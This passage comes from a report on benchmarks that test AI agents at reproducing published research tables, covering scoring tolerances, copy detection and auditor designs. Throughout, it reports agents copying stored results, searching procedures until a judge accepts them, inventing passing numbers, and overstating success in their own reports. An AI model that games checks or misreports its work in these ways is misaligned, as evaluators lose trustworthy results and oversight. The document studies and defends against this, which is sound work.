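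Artisan first submitted a script with the raw values, and the output judge rejected it. The agent then looked through the artifact again, found that the paper used adjusted values, and added the adjustment to its script, which passed. No other system in Baek and Pradel's comparison reproduced this table, although the scaffold they built Artisan on reproduced an easier one from the same paper.

Zid and colleagues say in their artifact abstract that the artifact includes the scripts behind the paper's figures and tables, and that the simplest way to run everything is with a single shell command. An evaluator could have followed the instructions, seen the program finish and still had four wrong p-values out of five. The difference does not affect the paper's conclusion, since none of the terms is statistically significant with or without the adjustment.

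### Searching for a procedure that fits

The feedback also creates a risk. An agent that learns after each submission which cells are right could try procedures until one fits, with no other reason to think the authors used it.

An agent could even guess the numbers directly. Because the judge checks every cell at once, the agent could find every value in a table of single-digit counts in at most ten submissions, by filling the table with zeros, then with ones, and so on. The method judge should reject a script of such guesses because it computes nothing. A search among procedures is harder to detect, since every candidate runs the released code and then applies a defensible statistical method to the output.

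Table 5 shows how such a search could go. The raw p-values would reveal the 0.93 for students. The agent might then try the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1, and reveal the 0.55. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment would complete the column. Hochberg's and Hommel's corrections would also complete it, although they have the stricter aim of limiting the chance of even one false finding. Because all three give the same five numbers, a perfect match does not establish which one the authors used.

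The methods do give different results on the paper's table for list comprehensions, another Python construct. For one term, the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment gives the printed p-value of 0.03, while Hochberg's and Hommel's methods would both give 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. An evaluator could routinely run this kind of check by testing the agent's procedure on a table, or on some cells, for which the agent received no feedback.

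In this case the agent had good grounds for its choice, because both the paper's methods section and the artifact's code specify Benjamini-Hochberg. The agent learned from the rejection that something was missing and used these two sources to identify it.

There is some evidence that agents search when they have a reason to. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests they could pass only by violating the task's specification. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the rate of such passes from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

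*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studied the problem in statistics. The researchers gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. If the method had been fixed in advance, about 5% of results should have been significant. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. In a separate test on real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose the same analysis again when the result was significant.

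*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a weaker effect on the calculations themselves. Its researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result best fitted a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The instruction mostly changed the agents' verdicts about what the estimates meant.

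None of these experiments asked an agent to match a published table. The authors' code already settles most choices in a reproduction, so an agent has fewer alternatives to try, and a wrong procedure is unlikely to match a large table of precise numbers by accident. The risk of a false match is greatest when a few cells depend on a step that the code leaves unclear. If the printed number is wrong, an agent that keeps adjusting its script until it matches could hide the error that an evaluation should find. Baek and Pradel did not measure how often Artisan's successful scripts came from this kind of trial and error.

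Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, avoid the problem by withholding the results from their agents. The agents rebuild social science analyses from the original data and a description of the methods, without the original code. Each agent fills in blank tables, using one script per table, and a program then compares the cells with the published values. Kohler and colleagues chose this design partly to stop agents from reworking their code until it matched the published results exactly. In earlier versions, agents that could see the results often copied them.

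An evaluator who has the authors' code could also compare the numbers only once, after the agent has committed to a script. But Artisan would then have stopped at the raw p-values in Table 5. Publishing every submission alongside the final script is a less restrictive precaution. Readers could then see whether the agent made one correction that the paper supports or worked through a list of alternatives.

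### How Baek and Pradel chose the test cases

To test Artisan, Baek and Pradel built Artisan-Bench, a set of 60 tables from 23 papers. They started with papers whose artifacts had both the Available and Reusable badges, drawn from four leading software engineering conferences in 2024 (ICSE, FSE, ASE and ISSTA). They then removed those that would be impractical to test.

| Reason for removal | Papers removed | Papers left |
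|---|---|---|
| Starting set | – | 114 |
| Artifact not packaged with Docker | 42 | 72 |
| Needs a non-public online service (OpenAI's models in seven cases, the blockchain service Etherscan in two) | 9 | 63 |
| Needs a graphics processor or other special hardware | 19 | 44 |
| States a running time above the eight-hour limit | 12 | 32 |
| Researchers could not reproduce any table by hand within eight hours | 9 | 23 |

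They made many of these cuts by keyword search, which may have removed some papers unnecessarily. For example, they took "tensorflow" as a sign that an artifact needs a graphics processor, although the TensorFlow library can also run on a CPU.

In the final round of exclusions, the researchers tried to reproduce the 32 remaining papers by hand and dropped nine that they could not reproduce, all of which had a Reusable badge. Two of the nine lacked datasets, two lacked raw data, two lacked the scripts that generated the results, two gave different output on each run, and one relied on a Docker image that was no longer accessible.

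The 23 remaining papers contained 89 tables. Baek and Pradel dropped 21 that described a method or an experimental setup, six that they could not reproduce, one that required 400 GB of memory and one whose results were entirely random from run to run. For 15 of the other 60 tables, the task covers only the part they could reproduce, and for four it leaves out entries that vary between runs.

They also corrected the target tables in 20 cases where they found an inconsistency between the paper and the artifact. An agent evaluating a new paper would not have these corrections. If a printed number were wrong, Artisan's output judge would reject a script that computed the right one.

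For each of the 60 tasks, the researchers wrote a reference script to prove the task was feasible. Thirty are full reproductions, which run the experiment again from the raw inputs. The other 30 are last-mile reproductions, which start from raw data that the paper's authors stored and recompute only the final table. A paper by Wallner and colleagues shows why the researchers accept both. Repeating the experiments for one of its tables would take hundreds of hours, so the script processes stored measurements. For another table, the script runs the experiment on a small example and analyses the new output.

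A last-mile reproduction can reveal mistakes in the analysis, but it cannot show that the experiment would produce the same data again. Artisan counts this kind of reproduction as a success because the results would often go unchecked without it.

### How many tables Artisan reproduced

Baek and Pradel compared Artisan with three general-purpose coding agents: SWE-agent, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. Artisan extends mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold that provides only the bash tool. The table shows the results with GPT-5.1, the strongest model they used, and includes two versions of Artisan, each with a component removed. They checked by hand how the matching scripts obtained their numbers and counted copied results as failures.

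| System | Full | Last-mile | Copied results | Mismatched results | Runtime or static error | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 38 | $0.32 | 6.5 min |
| OpenHands | 5 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 32 | $0.24 | 21.6 min |
| mini-swe-agent | 9 | 5 | 12 | 22 | 12 | $0.26 | 13.8 min |
| Artisan | 24 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 4 | $0.45 | 48.0 min |
| Artisan without output judge | 13 | 14 | 1 | 19 | 13 | $0.28 | 12.3 min |
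| Artisan without format tool | 17 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 3 | $0.46 | 52.0 min |

With GPT-5.1, Artisan reproduced 44 of the 60 tables and mini-swe-agent reproduced 14. Artisan also reproduced more tables with cheaper models than any other system did with GPT-5.1. It reproduced 24 with GPT-5 mini, at $0.14 per task, and 19 with DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, at $0.05.

The longer running time is mostly due to success, because a script that fails early never starts the long experiment. For the whole benchmark, the averages add up to about $27 in model fees and 48 hours of running time.

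The comparison with mini-swe-agent measures more than how well each system understands research code, because Artisan can submit repeatedly and learn which numbers are right, while the other agents have no such check. In practice this is a legitimate advantage, since anyone evaluating an artifact has the printed table to compare with. But the score of 44 comes from an agent working with a partly hidden answer key.

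Without the output judge, the number of successes fell from 44 to 27, which gives some idea of how much this matters. That is still well above 14, so the rest of Artisan's design also helps. Nine more scripts crashed and nine more gave the wrong numbers. An agent could avoid many of the crashes without knowing the target, by testing its script before submitting it. Baek and Pradel did not test a version that returned error messages without feedback on individual cells, so it is unclear how many of the 17 lost tables depended on the cell feedback.

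Without the format tool, Artisan reproduced 35 tables. The number of copied results rose from two to nine, apparently because copying a finished table was easier for the agent than formatting its own output.

### The tasks that no system solved

Ten of the tables were not reproduced by any system. Baek and Pradel trace six of these failures to the artifacts. In five of the six, the artifact contained saved results that its code no longer produces. Three of those five tables came from a paper by Bouzenia and Pradel about GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. The paper's artifact includes notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) that show the results of an earlier run. Rerunning them gives different numbers because some of the original code or data is missing. The agents kept trying to recover the old numbers, and the judge kept rejecting their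 attempts. For two other tables in the same paper, agents reran the notebooks and got the expected results.

A sixth table failed because the artifact's script for counting changed lines of code had a stray plus sign and left a term out of a sum. The agents ran the script, got the wrong counts and could not repair it.

The feedback gives the agent little help with saved results or faulty code. The agent sees the same question marks in both cases, but it has to discard the saved results in the first and fix the code in the second.

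### Limits of the evidence

Artisan accepts only exact matches, so it suits results that are the same on every run. Running times and many machine learning results vary slightly, so checking them would need an agreed tolerance. Artisan also handles only tables of numbers. Kohler and colleagues likewise restricted their main analysis to tables, because comparing figures requires models that interpret images, and the reliability of those models is uncertain.

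The benchmark covers about a fifth of the 114 papers with badges, and Baek and Pradel had already shown that every task in it could be done. The 73% success rate is therefore weak evidence about artifacts that need graphics processors, take days to run or lack a working container. Many tasks also share a paper with other tasks, so the 60 results are not independent.

The limits of 30 steps and $1 per task may have lowered the score. Artisan reached the step limit on 16 tasks and failed the same number. More steps might have let it complete some of these, but they would not help an agent that keeps trying to match outdated numbers.

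The choice of model probably lowered the score too. Baek and Pradel used a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1. A year later, Gunsilius and colleagues were testing GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may well reproduce more of these tables, and may also be better at finding a procedure that fits.

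## When a reproduced number counts as a match

Artisan's exact-match rule would fail an agent that got 79.1% where the paper reports 79.4%, even if the agent ran the released code correctly and the gap came from randomness in the program. Other benchmarks allow some difference, but they vary in how much they allow and which number they measure it from, so the same run can pass under one rule and fail under another.

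### Exact equality

Exact equality is easy to apply when a program's output never varies. If a count is off by even one, something has changed, so nobody has to choose a tolerance.

The rule wrongly rejects faithful runs when the output varies, even if the only cause is a different library version that rounds differently. Baek and Pradel left most such results out of their benchmark, but in three cases the papers' authors had warned that the artifact's output might differ slightly from the printed results, so Baek and Pradel used corrected tables as the targets. An evaluator who required the printed numbers could have failed an artifact that behaved as its authors said it would.

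### Intervals from repeated runs

An evaluator can run the code several times to measure how much a result varies. For *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ran each paper's code three times by hand. From the three results they calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. An agent solves a task only if its answer to every question about the paper falls inside the interval for that question.

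CORE-Bench is a weak test of how well intervals handle noisy experiments. Only 17 of its 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the other 164, the interval has no width, so the rule requires an exact match. Siegel and colleagues also left out papers with highly variable results. One program they rejected gave a "spike probability" of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

This rule doesn't depend on the number printed in the paper. Siegel and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could reproduce the code's output. They did not check whether the papers had reported that output correctly, so an agent can pass even if the paper's table contains a typing error.

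### The published score is one observation

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, set out a simple model of what a reproduction measures. Their benchmark has 1,029 tasks from 36 machine learning papers, and each task is to reproduce one number from a main table. They write the result of an attempt as

Y = μ + D + ε

- Y is the number the attempt produces.
- μ (mu) is the average result that the experiment would give over many runs if everyone carried it out as the paper specifies.
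- D is the shift in that average caused by departures from the specified experiment, such as a wrong setting or the wrong formula.
- ε (epsilon) is the random variation that remains from run to run. It averages zero.

Even the paper's authors don't know μ exactly. If they trained a model once and got 79.4%, another equally careful run might have given 78.9% or 79.8%. Many papers report the average of several runs with different seeds (the numbers that start a program's random number generator), but other seeds would have given a slightly different average. So the published score is a single observation with its own ε. It may also contain a D, if the authors' experiment differed from their description of it.

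Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of ε but not of D. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the paper did not specify how to combine four distances. Claude Sonnet 5 added them up and reported 60, but the intended figure was their mean, 15. A hundred more runs with the same formula would still have averaged about 60.

The model also splits the typical size of a miss into three parts:

E[(Y − μ)²] = (E[D])² + Var(D) + E[ε²]

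Here E is the average over repeated attempts and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is the shift common to all attempts. The second comes from an agent making different choices on each attempt, and the third is the randomness of the experiment itself. Clearer instructions can reduce the first two terms but not the third. Wang and colleagues use the equation to explain their approach and do not estimate the terms separately. They also point out that D = 0 does not prove an attempt was faithful, because two different procedures can have the same average.

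### How the interval works

Wang and colleagues estimated μ and the size of ε by having five people run each experiment on separate servers, starting from the same version of the code. The five could use coding agents but had to inspect what the agents did. If the paper did not specify the seeds, they had to choose them before seeing any scores. They could not keep repeating a valid run until the result came close to the published value.

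A new result counts as a match if it falls within

x̄ ± the larger of t(0.975, 4) × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 0.01 × |x̄|

Here x̄ is the mean of the five reference runs and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t(0.975, 4) is about 2.78, and 2.5% of Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs, lies above it. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate, so the interval has to be wider.

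The 1 under the square root allows for random variation in the new run, and the 1/5 allows for error in the mean of the five reference runs. The first expression simplifies to about 3.04 × s. The second is a floor of 1% of the mean, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign.

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for the mean, which describes where μ probably lies. The confidence interval is narrower, extending only t(0.975, 4) × s ÷ √5, or about 1.24 × s, either side of the sample mean. Using it to test single new runs would reject about a third of the faithful ones.

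When there are only a few reference runs, adding one narrows the interval considerably. The same formula would give 15.6 × s either side with two runs, 5.0 × s with three and 2.4 × s with ten.

### A worked example

In this invented example, five reference runs of an image classifier give accuracies of 79.1, 79.6, 79.4, 78.9 and 79.5%, with a mean of 79.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The first expression gives 3.04 × 0.29, or about 0.89, and 1% of the mean is 0.79. The larger figure applies, so any new result between about 78.4 and 80.2% is a match.

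The next table keeps the mean at 79.3 and changes only the spread.

| s | 3.04 × s | 1% of the mean | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 78.4 to 80.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 78.5 to 80.1 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 0.79 | 64.1 to 94.5 |

When s is 0.05, the runs are almost identical and the 1% floor applies. Without it, a new run could fail because of a trivial difference in rounding or hardware. The floor applied to 197 of the 1,029 tasks. With the floor, however, an agent could run the wrong method and still pass if two methods in a table differ by half a point.

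When s is 5, the interval runs about 15 points either side of the mean. An agent that lost ten points through a serious mistake would still pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the agent ran the right experiment. Large spreads are fairly common. In 328 of the 1,029 tasks, the highest and lowest reference runs differed by more than 10% of the published score.

An 80% interval would be stricter, at about 1.68 × s, but it would reject one faithful run in five. In one set of runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash on the original code, switching from a 95% interval to an 80% interval cut the success rate from 67.6% to 47.7%.

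Averaging several new runs is a better remedy for noisy experiments. If the agent ran the experiment five times and the evaluator compared the mean with the paper's, the interval for s = 5 would shrink from 15.2 to about 8.8 points either side, but this would take five times as much computing.

The reference runs can also be wrong. The formula assumes that D is zero for all five runs. Wang and colleagues had the reproducers cross-check their setups against the paper, but all five could still misread it in the same way. The interval would then have the wrong centre, and an agent that repeated the mistake would pass. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify from five results.

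### RECLAIM's match target

Five reference runs are impractical for most evaluators. They can instead compare the new result with the published score, using an allowed difference fixed in advance. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

They chose one result per paper, which they call the match target. It consists of the cheapest configuration in the paper that still supports its central claim, and the value that configuration produced. Papers tend to feature their largest model or their full set of benchmarks, which can be very expensive to rerun, but a smaller experiment in the same paper often supports the same claim.

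Salunkhe and colleagues use SharpZO as their running example. SharpZO adapts models that handle both images and text. It only runs the model forward and compares the outputs, whereas most such methods compute gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The target to match is an accuracy of 79.42% on the test set of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, using the CLIP ViT-B/16 model and 16 training examples per class. They estimate that this takes 0.07 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

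The evaluators fix the metric, the value to be reproduced and the data before any agent starts, which removes the temptation to choose an easier result later. The agent receives all three but has to work out the configuration from the paper, which makes the task more realistic.

The test depends on the kind of claim. For 62 of the 100 papers, the agent's result has to be close to a stated value. It must fall within the authors' tolerance if they give one, and otherwise within 5% of the published value. For SharpZO, that means a result between about 75.4% and 83.4%. For another 21 papers, the method has to beat a baseline, an existing method used for comparison, and for 14 the result has to clear a threshold. Of the remaining three papers, one has the size of an improvement as its target, one has a range, and one has no recorded type.

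A tolerance of 5% is simple and predictable, but it doesn't account for how much a result varies. It also allows a much narrower range for small numbers than for large ones. One RECLAIM target is a classification accuracy of 93.12%, so anything from 88.5 to 97.8% passes. Another is an optimality gap (how far a solution falls short of the best possible one) of 3.25%, so only 3.09 to 3.41% passes. If the classifier's result had been reported as an error rate of 6.88%, its passing range would be much narrower too.

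The next table applies the three rules to the invented classifier from the worked example, with a published accuracy of 79.4%.

| New result | Exact equality | Interval from five runs (78.4 to 80.2) | Within 5% of published score (75.4 to 83.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.4 | Match | Match | Match |
| 79.0 | No match | Match | Match |
| 76.0 | No match | No match | Match |
| 81.5 | No match | No match | Match |
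| 74.0 | No match | No match | No match |

The 5% rule accepts 76.0, although the reference runs suggest that a faithful attempt would almost never score so low. For a noisier experiment, the rule would instead reject many faithful runs. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent carried out a faithful experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human runs on their own machines for comparison, so they could not tell how many of these misses came from seeds or hardware rather than the agent.

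### Why a better score can fail

In the worked example, an agent that scored 85% would fail. Wang and colleagues apply their interval in both directions, regardless of whether higher or lower numbers are better, and RECLAIM does the same for its point estimates.

The comparison is meant to check whether the agent ran the experiment that the paper describes. If that experiment gives about 79%, a score of 85% suggests that the agent did something differently. It may have trained the model for longer, tested it on an easier subset or let test data leak into the training data.

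An agent might improve a score legitimately by repairing a real bug in the released code. The new number still doesn't match the paper, but an evaluator should report it as a discrepancy to investigate, not simply as the agent's failure. A one-sided rule makes sense when the claim is one-sided. If a paper claims only that its method exceeds 85% accuracy, then a reproduced accuracy of 90% supports the claim. RECLAIM's threshold targets work this way.

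### Graded scores and ratings

A pass-or-fail rule treats an agent that narrowly misses the target the same as one that never starts the program. RECLAIM therefore also gives each run a score from 0 to 10. A language model assigns the score by reading the logs and output files.

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | The agent ran the right experiment and met the target. If the result varies, the agent fixed the seed or averaged several runs. |
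| 9 | The same, but from a single run without a fixed seed. |
| 8 | The agent met the target, with minor caveats. |
| 7 | The result was just outside the tolerance, or inside it with an unresolved departure from the paper's procedure, or met all but one part of the claim. |
| 6 | The agent measured the right quantity but clearly missed the target. |
| 5 | The authors had released no evaluation code. The agent rebuilt it in good faith, ran it in full and got a different result. |
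| 4 | The experiment ran, but with large deviations, partial coverage or an unchecked rewrite. |
| 3 | The right experiment was under way when time or memory ran out. |
| 2 | The program failed early, or the agent worked on the wrong task. |
| 1 | There was nothing to verify. |
| 0 | The agent misrepresented how it got the number, or what it had achieved. |

A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and a score of 6 or 7 counts as a partial one. The grader cannot loosen the tolerance to accept a near miss.

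The scale preserves information that a simple success rate would lose. The most common scores were 4, with 72 runs, and 6, with 60. A success rate would count all 132 runs as failures, though an evaluator could learn much more from a run that scored 6 than from one that scored 4.

A single score combines how close the result was, how faithfully the agent followed the paper and how honestly it reported its work. Two runs can both score 7 when one followed the paper's procedure and narrowly missed the target, while the other hit the target using a different procedure. An evaluator would want to follow up on these runs differently. Averaging scores hides even more, since a 10 and a 0 have the same mean as two 5s.

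Graded scores also need more judgement than a numerical comparison. Three people also graded the runs, one person per run. Salunkhe and colleagues report the agreement between these people and the model on whether a run counted as reproduced, but not on whether it deserved a 4 or a 6.

Other agents rate a paper's reproducibility as a whole, which is too coarse for the same reason a badge is. A paper might get a good rating because nine minor tables matched, even though the table supporting its main claim did not.

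### Running times and hardware

Running times depend on the processor, the memory and what else the computer is running. On a newer machine, a program may take half as long as it did in the paper, so a faithful run would fail every numerical test above. In their calls for artifacts, conferences therefore ask reviewers to look for the same trends rather than the exact figures.

A prediction interval helps only if the new run uses hardware comparable to that of the reference runs. Even then, it can be too wide to be useful. One of the ReproBridge papers reports how long a pass through the training data takes. An agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. Both times fell inside the intervals, so checking the reported number against them could not reveal that it was a projection rather than a measurement.

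Ratios usually transfer better between machines than running times do. Suppose a paper reports that an old program takes 120 seconds and a new one 60, and that they take 50 and 26 seconds on the evaluator's computer. Neither time is close to the original, but the speedup is 1.92 compared with the paper's 2.0, which is within 5%. One of RECLAIM's targets is such a ratio, a 1.76-fold speedup in generating video.

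Ratios can change too. If the old program spends most of its time waiting for a disk, for example, a faster disk will shrink the new program's advantage. This limits how widely the speedup applies, but it doesn't make the paper wrong.

To check a trend automatically, an evaluator has to write it down before the run, because an agent that can define the trend after seeing the output will probably find one that fits. "The new method is faster" is too vague if a paper tests ten inputs. A usable version might require the new method to be faster on at least nine of them, by a margin that grows with input size.

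### A cell, a table and a claim

A match can refer to a single number, a complete table or a paper's conclusion. ReproBridge tests individual cells, and only those for the paper's own method. Artisan has to regenerate a table. RECLAIM starts from the paper's central claim but usually checks it with one number.

A faithful run is much less likely to match every cell in a table than to match a single cell. Each cell has a 95% chance of landing inside its 95% interval. If a table has 20 cells that vary independently, the chance that all 20 land inside their intervals is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of faithful runs would fail if every cell had to match. Cells from the same run often rise and fall together, so the actual chance may be higher, but an evaluator checking a whole table should use wider intervals or allow a few misses.

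A reproduction can match every cell and still contradict the paper's claim. Suppose a paper reports 79.4% for a new method and 78.8% for an old one, and a reproduction gives 78.9% and 79.2%. Each number is within 1% of its printed value, but the old method now scores higher. A claim can also hold when neither cell matches. With a newer version of a library, both methods might score five points lower, with the new method still ahead.

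The SharpZO target has the same gap. The paper claims that its method improves on others, but the target is a single accuracy for SharpZO, so an agent can match it without running any competing method.

RECLAIM's 21 baseline targets directly test whether the new method scores higher than the baseline, by any margin, so 41% against 40% passes. Salunkhe and colleagues reason that a small improvement still counts. But when results are noisy, a single comparison is weak evidence. If two methods are equally good, the new one will score higher about half the time by luck. If its true advantage equals one standard deviation of the run-to-run noise, it will still score lower about a quarter of the time. Several runs of each method would give a more reliable answer.

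Even a perfectly regenerated table can support a false conclusion. If the authors accidentally trained their model on the test data, rerunning their code will repeat the mistake and produce the same inflated score. The agent will have reproduced the result, but someone will have to examine the experiment itself to find the error.

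## Telling a new measurement from a copied one

An agent can match a published number without running anything. The number is in the paper, and often also in the artifact, in a results file or a notebook saved with its output. Stricter numerical tests don't help, because an agent that copies SharpZO's 79.42% passes an exact-match rule, while an agent that runs the experiment may get 79.0% and fail.

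Baek and Pradel often saw agents copy existing results while they were developing Artisan. In one case, an agent had to regenerate a table about Unimocg, a system that works out which functions in a program call which others. The agent found a summary file in the artifact that already contained the table's results, and it submitted a script that copied the file.

### Three ways to get the right table

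Baek and Pradel sort scripts with correct output into three groups, according to how they obtain the numbers.

A copied result comes straight from the paper or from a stored results file. The Unimocg script is a single line that copies the contents of the summary file to where Artisan expects the answer, without running any of the artifact's programs.

A last-mile reproduction recomputes the table from raw data that the authors stored, as in the script that processes Wallner and colleagues' stored measurements.

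A full reproduction reruns the experiment and then analyses the new output. For another table in the same paper, the script starts the authors' container, installs a compatible version of the numerical library NumPy, runs the authors' tool on a small example called "ping pong", and passes the results to their analysis program. "Full" refers to the steps the script covers, so the experiment itself can be small.

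Whether a reproduction is full or last-mile depends on what counts as raw input. Zid and colleagues' artifact contains the results of developers' programming tasks, and Baek and Pradel count rerunning the statistics on those results as a full reproduction. The results are raw input because no script could recruit the developers again. If a program had generated the data, rerunning only the statistics would be a last-mile reproduction.

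### Whether last-mile work should count

The main argument for accepting last-mile work is that many results that are expensive to reproduce would otherwise go unchecked. A last-mile script also directly tests the analysis code, where mistakes are common.

However, a last-mile script doesn't check the stored data. If the authors collected the data with a faulty program, or with a different version from the one they released, the script will still produce the table printed in the paper. This is a realistic worry because some artifacts in Baek and Pradel's benchmark had saved results that the released code no longer generates. Also, "raw data" can mean a log of every run or just a file of averages, and a script that only rounds averages does little more than copy them.

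Other researchers decide in advance what an agent may reuse. In the ReproBridge benchmark, Wang and colleagues let agents start from the original authors' trained model in 398 of the 1,029 tasks, where the result concerns only the model's evaluation. The other tasks require the full procedure. A score file supplied with the code never counts as a measurement. Under RECLAIM's grading instructions, an agent that copies a number from the original authors' results file and says so can receive at most 4 points out of 10.

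Artisan's 44 successes include 20 last-mile reproductions. Without them, its success rate would fall from 73% to 40%. Last-mile reproductions deserve credit, but an evaluator should report them separately and name the file each one started from, so that readers know which part of the experiment nobody has repeated.

### Where agents find the answers

Baek and Pradel took a sample of 30 copied-result scripts and worked out where the numbers came from.

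| Source of the numbers | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Results files stored in the artifact | 12 |
| The table in the paper, after converting the PDF to text | 7 |
| Output saved in the artifact's notebooks | 7 |
| Other passages in the paper | 3 |
| A copy of the paper that the agent found online | 1 |

The answer came from the artifact in 19 cases and from the paper in 11. Baek and Pradel do not explain how they chose the sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide. They conclude that nobody can block every route to the answer in advance, and that inspecting the finished script is better.

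### Artisan's method judge

Once a script has produced the right numbers, the method judge uses a language model (GPT-5 mini) to read it and assign it to one of the three groups. If the model classifies the script as a copied result, Artisan rejects it and prompts the agent for a more complete method.

Baek and Pradel tested Artisan on their 60 tables with and without this judge, using GPT-5.1 as the agent's model.

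| Outcome | With method judge | Without method judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction | 24 | 9 |
| Last-mile reproduction | 20 | 18 |
| Copied result | 2 | 21 |
| *All scripts with matching numbers* | *46* | *48* |
| Wrong numbers or an error | 14 | 12 |

The agent matched 48 tables without the judge and 46 with it, but 21 of the 48 matches were copies. An evaluator who compared only the number of matches would have preferred the version that copied more. With the judge, full reproductions replaced most of the copies, which suggests that the agent could often have run the experiment and copied because copying was easier.

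To measure the judge's accuracy, Baek and Pradel gave it the 30 copied-result scripts and their own 60 reference scripts.

| Actual method | Judged full | Judged last-mile | Judged copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (30) | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Last-mile (30) | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| Copied (30) | 0 | 3 | 27 |

The judge classified 73 of the 90 scripts correctly, or 81%. In 12 of its 17 mistakes, it confused full with last-mile reproduction, which doesn't affect whether Artisan accepts a script. It was right about whether to accept a script in 85 of the 90 cases. It let through three of the 30 copies and rejected two of the 60 genuine scripts.

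The judge's labels are less reliable as a description of what a script did. The judge labelled 11 of the 30 last-mile scripts "full", so a reader relying on the label would often think someone had repeated an experiment when nobody had.

The error rates may also differ in practice. Baek and Pradel wrote the 60 genuine scripts themselves, and an agent's scripts may be messier and harder to classify. An agent can also try again after a rejection. If each copied script had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an agent that submitted five would get at least one through about 41% of the time. But the judge's mistakes are probably not independent, and only two copies remained among Artisan's 60 final scripts.

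### A false alarm from reading without running

One of the two genuine scripts the judge rejected was the short script for Zid and colleagues' study of Python code. Its last line copies a text file of results from the artifact's folders, as the Unimocg script does.

The authors' R program had just written this file, whereas Unimocg's authors had stored theirs. The judge treated the R program's file as stored too. It could not check, because it can read scripts but not run them.

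Baek and Pradel suggest using a separate agent as a more capable judge. Artisan already runs every submission in a fresh container, so a simpler solution may be to delete the file beforehand and check whether the script recreates it.

### RECLAIM's auditor

An auditor can use more evidence than a script can, including the log of an agent's commands, the output of each program and the files left behind. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the auditor that grades every run. They instruct it to treat the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims.

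The auditor receives the paper's claim, the target number, a list of the run's files and the scoring rules. It then looks for the command that produced each reported number and checks that the command used the right data, procedure and scale. If it can't tell from the records, the auditor writes its own scoring program and applies it to the saved outputs. For an image classifier, for example, it could recount how many of the saved predictions were correct. It never repeats the experiment, so a recount would also confirm a score based on predictions that the agent had made up.

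The auditor marks each problem it finds as low, medium or high severity. Ordinary software then applies the penalties, so the model can't overlook a serious violation when it chooses a score. Any high-severity problem, such as the agent reporting a number from the paper or writing a constant into its code, sets the score to zero. The software also cuts a score of 6 or more to 1 if the auditor found no evidence that the experiment ran.

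High-severity problems affected 53 runs, but not all of these involved copying, since an agent could also get a zero for measuring the wrong model or dataset, perhaps by mistake. In a separate analysis, Salunkhe and colleagues identified nine runs out of 400 in which the main failure was a specific kind of copying, where the agent ran the right experiment, missed the target, and reported a passing number from the authors' files instead.

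The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for an audit. Agents reported success in 128 runs, while the auditor confirmed success in 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed.

The three people who also graded RECLAIM's runs covered all 396 that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. On whether a run had reproduced its target, the auditor's agreement with them gave an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines precision (the share of the auditor's successes that the people also accepted) with recall (the share of the people's successes that the auditor found):

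F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Salunkhe and colleagues do not report the two parts separately. If the people also accepted 73 runs, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that they and the auditor both accepted about 60 runs, and that each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. The score reflects every reason for rejecting a run, including near misses, so it doesn't show how often the auditor catches a copied number. Only one person graded each run, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

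The record of the agent's commands has a weakness as evidence: the scaffold keeps it in a folder that the agent can edit, and nothing would detect a change.

### ReproBridge's Finder, Refuter and panel

Wang and colleagues divide the audit in ReproBridge among several roles to reduce the risk of false accusations. An automatic screen picks out suspicious results. A Finder then reads the code and logs and proposes specific violations. A Refuter tries to overturn each one by checking the evidence, whether the problem affected the measurement, and whether the task allowed what the agent did. If the Finder and Refuter still disagree, a panel considers the evidence and other possible explanations.

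A violation must belong to one of five classes. The examples below are invented.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying a value without measuring it | The agent reads the score from the authors' results file. |
| Substituting the measuring instrument | The agent replaces the benchmark's scoring program with a more lenient one. |
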